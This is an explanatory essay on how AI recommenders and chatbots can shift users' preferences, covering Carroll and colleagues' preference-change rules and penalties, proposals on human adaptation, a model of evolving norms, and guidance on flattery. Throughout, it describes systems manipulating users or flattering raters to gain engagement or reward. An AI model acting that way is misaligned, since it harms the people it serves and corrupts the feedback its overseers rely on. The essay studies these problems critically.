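A system that follows a user's initial preferences gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can lock the user into those preferences. If Bob is already a believer when the developer measures his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will try to win him back if he loses interest. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same. A company comes close to following initial preferences if it trains a reward model once and then trains a chatbot to score well on it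 over long conversations.

The rule can even push someone away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

Serving a user's current preferences at each moment can reward a model for changing them. One argument for this rule is that the current person has to live through each moment, and recommenders trained to maximize long-term engagement roughly follow it. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory scores -100 because he doesn't want it, but each later one scores +100 because he has changed. Turning him into a believer therefore gives a positive total from the third step.

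The argument for serving final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. But the rule does not limit how a system influences its judges, since only their opinion at the end counts. Carroll and colleagues say that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Flattery or a confident tone can then raise the answer's score by changing the rater's mind.

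A system that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from slow influence, but it can still gain from influence that works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets attention today but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks further ahead can take that loss into account, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove some kinds of manipulation and encourage others.

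A developer could also have the system serve the preferences a person would have developed without it. This allows for ordinary changes of mind but doesn't let the system help anyone improve beyond those changes. It can still harm Derek, who without the system would have kept his wish to be a poet.

Forbidding all influence is safer but often leaves the system nothing to do. In most of the 2024 paper's examples, doing nothing was the only optimal policy under this rule. A ban would also rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use in order to change.

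Under Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, a system may influence people only if every version of the user would do at least as well with it as without it. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. In the example above, the test excludes the policy that changes the user, because the old version's score falls from 5 to 2. But suppose life without the system would score 1 by the old preferences and 4 by the new ones. Both policies would then pass. The old version would prefer the neutral policy and the new version would prefer the one that changes the user, so the proposal would allow either.

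The remaining option is to pick one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would have without certain biases. Someone then has to decide what counts as a bias. In the example, a developer who favors the old version of the user gets the same answer as from using initial preferences, and one who favors the new version gets the opposite answer.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules they examined either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no definitive answer. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change even without a theory of how to do it.

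### Penalizing a recommender for changing its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues took a more practical approach in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They proposed that, before releasing a recommender, companies predict how it would change its users.

Companies can't observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from what users saw and what they chose. It assumes a rule for how people choose, then trains a model to estimate preferences that would explain the choices. The company can then simulate the same users with a new recommender, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next one.

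The company also needs to decide which changes are acceptable. The researchers used two reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop with a random feed. They then trained a recommender to maximize

engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by random-feed preferences

with equal weight on each. The second and third terms score the same chosen items as the first, but by the preferences the user would have had in the reference cases. A recommender that makes users love something they would otherwise have disliked gains on the first term but loses on the other two.

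The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but only when measured by users' preferences after it had changed them. The penalty greatly improved the other two scores. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but a company might find hard to accept.

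A real company would have to estimate its users' preferences, and using estimates made the unpenalized recommender look better than it was. Its estimated score was 2.1 when measured against random-feed preferences, but its true score was −1.1. The estimates still correctly ranked the penalized version higher. In this test, the method was better at comparing recommenders than at measuring how much harm one of them does.

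The researchers also designed the simulation to give the recommender an incentive to change users' preferences. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably and were therefore easier to engage, so shifting people toward those preferences could increase engagement. The results therefore show that a penalty can work when this incentive exists, but not how strong the incentive is on a real platform.

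### The missing baseline

Several of these methods depend on knowing what a person would have wanted without the system. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could consider all the available content, but no such person exists, so they use the random feed instead. In their simulation, the random feed moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the other recommenders, so what counted as no influence differed between the two reference points.

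The ranker would also affect a random feed on a real platform. If political parties write harsher posts because the ranker rewards them, a random sample of posts will contain that harshness too. People with a random feed on TipTop also spent less time on the app, so the comparison would include whatever they did instead, perhaps on another platform with its own ranker.

The baseline is even less clear for a chatbot. Someone who couldn't ask it about a quarrel might ask a friend, search the web or ask nobody. The sycophancy experiments showed that the choice of baseline matters, because an agreeable chatbot can seem to have a large effect compared with a critical one but little compared with a neutral one.

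An uncertain baseline can also change which policy a rule picks. Return to the policy that scores 2 by the old preferences and 9 by the new ones, but suppose there is now a probability p that the user would have developed the new preferences anyway. Judged by the preferences the user would have had without the system, this policy has an expected score of

2 × (1 − p) + 9 × p = 2 + 7p

The neutral policy still scores 5, so the policy that changes the user scores higher if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. A company should therefore choose the neutral policy if it estimates p at 30%, and the policy that changes the user if it estimates p at 60%. If changing users is profitable, the company has a reason to prefer the higher estimate.

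A company could estimate p by withholding the system from randomly chosen people and seeing how their preferences develop. But those people would still talk to friends who use the system and read what its users write, so the experiment would measure the effect of losing access while others still have it. Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

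## Proposals to make human adaptation part of the alignment target

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups of researchers proposed that developers should plan for people's adaptation to AI, limit it, or sometimes refuse to adjust their systems to it. For example, if a company's users have become curt with its chatbot and now prefer flattery, these proposals bear on whether the company should train its next model to match those habits and preferences.

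These are different kinds of change. Someone who types "to English" instead of "Could you translate this, please?" wants the same translation as before, so only the form of the request has changed. Someone who now prefers praise to an accurate review of their business plan has changed what they count as a good answer.

### Teaching people to use AI

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that alignment includes both adjusting AI to people and helping people understand, criticize and adapt to AI. The second part includes teaching people how AI works, helping them judge when to trust it, and studying how it affects their work and relationships. The researchers reviewed 411 computing papers from 2019 to early 2024 and found little on teaching people about AI or on its wider effects on society.

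The best argument for including human adaptation in the alignment target is that many faults appear only when people use a system. Proponents cite two studies of problems that a developer would have missed by testing only the model. In one, explanations that AI developers considered effective didn't help people find the AI's errors. In the other, AI assistance changed how people wrote, which created new requirements for the next writing assistant.

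Helping people adapt can also reduce harm directly. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of sums right but only 70% of legal citations. If a user trusts the citations as much as the sums, three in ten of the citations they accept will be wrong. If the user learns to look up every citation, they avoid most of the harm, even though the model hasn't changed.

But a company could then leave the citations unfixed and call the users' extra work alignment. The definition from Shen and colleagues partly guards against this, because it includes criticizing AI, and they want people to be able to spot and stop harmful behavior. They also keep human values as the goal, but they don't provide a way to decide which adaptations are improvements, or when a company should fix the model instead of teaching its users.

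They also suggest forecasting how people's values will change and preparing AI for those changes. Such a forecast could be performative. If a company expects people to want more agreeable chatbots and builds them, people may come to expect agreement because they are used to those chatbots.

### Letting both partners change

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) trained both partners at once. They compare this to a chess grandmaster working with an engine, where the best results come when each learns from the other's strengths. They argue that if only the AI adapts, the team can't make full use of strategies that people wouldn't have thought of.

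They tested the idea with a navigation game on an 8×8 grid with obstacles. The AI moves around the grid but sees only a 3×3 area. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. The team gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, 5 per collision and a small amount for each symbol in a message.

The AI and its partner have a fixed vocabulary but learn when to use each message. One network takes the state of the game, the AI's uncertainty and the AI's recent errors as input, and picks a code that shapes the AI's message. The partner keeps a table of what to say in each situation and sometimes revises the table after hearing from the AI. Over many games, the two can settle on signals that nobody designed.

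Li and Song also limit how far each partner may move from its original behavior:

penalty = λ × max(0, D − budget)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The weight λ rises as long as the partner is over budget. Suppose that in some situation the partner originally says "north" half the time and "east" the other half. If it now says "north" 80% of the time, D is 0.19, which is within a budget of 0.2. At 90%, D is 0.37, which is over budget, so a penalty applies.

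This limits the size of a change, regardless of its direction. Saying "east" 80% of the time incurs the same penalty whether or not there is a wall to the east. A similar limit on how much people change would not distinguish learning to spot a bad argument from learning to fall for one.

The starting point also matters, especially for a company that releases successive models. If the company measured each change from the user's latest behavior, the first model could move "north" from 50% to 80%, and the second could move it from 80% to 99%, which would count as only 0.18 against the budget. Measured from the original 50%, the whole change counts as 0.64, more than three times the budget. Li and Song keep the original behavior as their reference, and a company that borrowed their method would have to do the same.

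In Li and Song's simulations, teams in which both partners adapted reached the goal 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. The human partner was simulated by a neural network that made occasional random mistakes. The teams in which only the AI adapted also lacked the learned signals, an automated instructor, and a component that matched the partners' internal representations, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from mutual adaptation.

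Even the 85.5% is hard to interpret, because Li and Song ran 15 further experiments with different settings, and the best version succeeded only 15.6% of the time. The paper's main text doesn't explain the difference.

They acknowledge that their approach raises ethical questions about AI shaping people's behavior. The budgets are their technical answer, and they say that how large a budget should be needs broader discussion. Each game lasted at most 80 steps, so the experiments could not measure habits that develop over months.

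### Limits on how a system may shape someone

Someone setting such a budget for real people would first have to decide what to measure. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the idea that people have several layers of preferences, from passing wants and practical goals to their sense of identity and their values. These layers change, partly through contact with AI, so they argue that satisfying a person's preferences isn't enough.

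Their proposed system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** the system mustn't create too much conflict between the person's layers of preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person, looking back, mustn't strongly prefer an alternative that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences mustn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
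- **Epistemic integrity:** the system mustn't make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

One of the paper's examples is a recommender that shows increasingly fast videos, which may shorten people's attention spans. Suppose a user of an app with this recommender wants to read more books but watches short videos when tired. The coherence limit allows the app to reduce this conflict between immediate wants and longer-term plans either by making it easier to stop watching or by keeping the user watching until they no longer care about books.

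Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as serving a user's final preferences. It works if, after a month, the user still wants to read and regrets the lost evenings, but a user who no longer cares about books may have no regrets.

That leaves bounded influence to protect the user who has lost interest. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap between the person's preferences with the system and under the baseline:

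total influence = Σ distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline)

Suppose the user would originally choose a short video over a book chapter 20% of the time. With the app, this rises to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% over four weeks. If it would have stayed at 20% without the app, the weekly differences add up to 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 points, which is above a limit of 50. But if the company's baseline is a rival app that would have produced 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%, the differences add up to only 20 points, and the app passes.

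Adding up the gaps also counts a lasting change again every week, so even a permanent shift of 5 points would exceed the 50-point limit in the eleventh week. A tutor who gave someone a lasting love of mathematics could therefore exceed the limit, unless the baseline already included good teaching. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education.

They also cap the gap at any one moment. As written, this doesn't limit the speed of change, because a system could reach the cap in the first week, although they describe it as a speed limit.

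Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their criteria are the only correct ones. They say that doing nothing is a poor baseline when someone is already addicted or suffers discrimination, and they leave the measurements and limits open. They answer the charge of vagueness by saying that developers already make these choices implicitly, and that a formal framework makes them state the choices openly. This would help outsiders challenge a convenient baseline, like the rival app, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing one.

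### Assistants in a society whose norms move

Many people's preferences can change together as society changes. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind model what happens when everyone has a personal assistant that learns from their past behavior. In the simplest version, V is the user's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the set of values that currently works best in society:

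change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from society at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. The researchers call α "alignment strength". It measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user toward its picture of them, which is always somewhat out of date. If society's norms move steadily at speed v, the user ends up behind them by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

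The table uses the paper's default drift (v = 0.002) and learning rate (w = 0.05). The last column shows how much of the initial gap remains 120 steps after a sudden change in norms, calculated with the same equations.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Lag behind steadily moving norms | Gap left 120 steps after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 | Under 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 6% |
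| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 5% |

An assistant with a strong pull holds the user back much less if it updates quickly. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 users. They describe strongly aligned users as "trapped" after a large sudden change, but they also prove that the model always recovers from a single shock, so "trapped" here means slow to recover.

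Users may not notice that they are falling behind. In this model, the gap between the user and the assistant's picture of them settles at v / λ however strongly the assistant pulls on the user, so an assistant that holds the user back a lot seems to fit them as well as one that barely affects them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and a sycophantic assistant makes it worse by hiding the remaining gap.

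Society can slow down as well. In an extended version of the model, its norms partly follow what people already value. If norms respond to people as quickly as people learn from society, then without assistants, norms move at half the speed of outside events. With assistants, they move at a third of the speed of outside events when α and λ are both 0.1, and at a seventh if α rises to 0.5.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that when norms move steadily, stronger alignment always makes users worse off. But their model almost guarantees this, because alignment strength in it only pulls people toward their past, and "worse off" means further from society's current norms. The result doesn't show that an assistant should be less faithful to what its user wants today.

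The larger problem is that norms can get worse. If a society becomes more tolerant of cruelty, then under the model, a person who resists this change counts as badly adapted. The researchers acknowledge this and say that a stronger tie to past values might protect people from some harmful changes.

When a change is worth following, one proposal is for the assistant to reduce its pull on a user who falls behind and to update its picture of the user faster. In simulations, doing both worked, but reducing the pull alone wasn't enough, because the assistant still had an outdated picture and drew users back once the pull returned. A real assistant couldn't observe the right values for current conditions, so it would have to rely on a substitute, perhaps what most people approve of.

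### Standards for a good assistant

A developer can avoid following every change in users' preferences by setting a standard for good assistance that doesn't depend on them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, as people expect of a doctor or a teacher. Preferences still matter, because an assistant has to know whether its user wants a train or a flight.

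Some researchers argue that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people form them for reasons, and sometimes in bad conditions. People can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings without becoming better informed. Training on human feedback already relies on standards beyond what raters enjoy. Developers typically ask raters which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy more.

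On this view, a good assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants. If someone is choosing between two careers that are hard to compare, the assistant helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It may also try to talk an angry person out of hurting someone.

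The people who set the standard have also adapted to AI. Raters who are used to flattering chatbots, for example, may think a good assistant flatters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society has to decide on the standards collectively, and they don't offer a final list. Standards chosen this way still wouldn't be independent of AI, but people can argue about a written standard in a way they can't argue about millions of thumbs-up ratings.

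A shared standard could also make people more alike. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to include fixed values chosen by the developer. Suppose two separate groups need values of +1 and −1 to do well in their own communities, and the developer's values are at 0. If the assistant gives the developer's values as much weight as the user's, and α and w are at their default settings, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. This objection is strongest against an assistant that promotes particular opinions, since a rule against lying or flattery leaves people freer to disagree about everything else.

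### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for its general-purpose Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but says Claude's behavior may fall short of it. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to someone who just wants working code. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

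OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2025 version says a model shouldn't flatter users, steer them toward its own agenda, or encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The model may sympathize with a user's reasons for holding a view, but it shouldn't change its answer to a factual question just to agree.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that training follows it. OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when it released the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

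General principles are also open to interpretation. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues want Anthropic to base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. That would give outsiders a standard that the company can't rewrite, but human rights law offers little guidance on questions such as how warmly a chatbot should praise a poem. According to Anthropic's constitution, rigid rules can fail in unforeseen situations, whereas judgment can adapt. Tomašev and colleagues think judgment should cope better with changing norms, but judgment is harder for outsiders to check than a clear rule.

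### Curt prompts and a taste for flattery

None of the five proposals directly answers whether the next model should match users who have become curt or now prefer flattery. Applying their criteria gives roughly these answers:

| Proposal | Users have become curt | Users now prefer flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional alignment | Match, and teach users when more detail helps | Teach users to recognize flattery; no clear rule for training |
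| Co-alignment | Match, since short messages save effort | Depends on what the training rewards; the budget only limits the change |
| Constructive Alignment | Match, if users don't regret it later | Refuse if it makes their factual beliefs less accurate; otherwise depends on the baseline |
| Adapting to changing norms | Match | Match, if flattery has become the norm |
| Role-based standards | Match | Refuse, but allow warmth and encouragement |

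Curt prompts are the easier case. The next model should learn to understand them, because they may make up a growing share of real requests. It doesn't have to answer curtly, since someone who types "fix this" may still want a full explanation. If the average prompt has become shorter only because new users write short ones, the model also has to keep serving people who write long ones.

When people shorten their prompts, they leave out details such as the audience or purpose, and the model has to guess them. The better it guesses, the less users need to say, and the more choices the model makes for them. This hardly matters for a translation, but "fix this" on a contract could mean correcting the spelling or changing the terms. A developer could train the model to accept short prompts but ask a question when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

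The proposals disagree about flattery because only some of them have a standard other than what people currently want. The role-based answer seems best for advice. A person who asks whether a business plan will work usually needs to know, even if they enjoy hearing yes. The sycophancy experiments also suggest that people don't always recognize agreement as bias, so their ratings are weak evidence that they knowingly chose it. Someone who asks for encouragement before going on stage is different, because they know what they are asking for and why.

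People who like flattery may want a kinder tone, a more favorable verdict, or both. Suppose users give an answer 1 extra point for warmth and 2 for agreeing with them. A warm answer that points out a fatal flaw in their plan gets 1 point, and a cold answer that approves the plan gets 2. A model trained on these ratings would learn to approve the plan. To avoid this, the developer could ask users to compare only answers that reach the same verdict, and could use a separate accuracy test to decide which verdict is right.

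In practice, a model's tone is hard to separate from its verdicts. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic. A developer who trains a model to match users' taste in tone should therefore check whether its verdicts have changed, for example by having it review the same flawed business plans before and after training.
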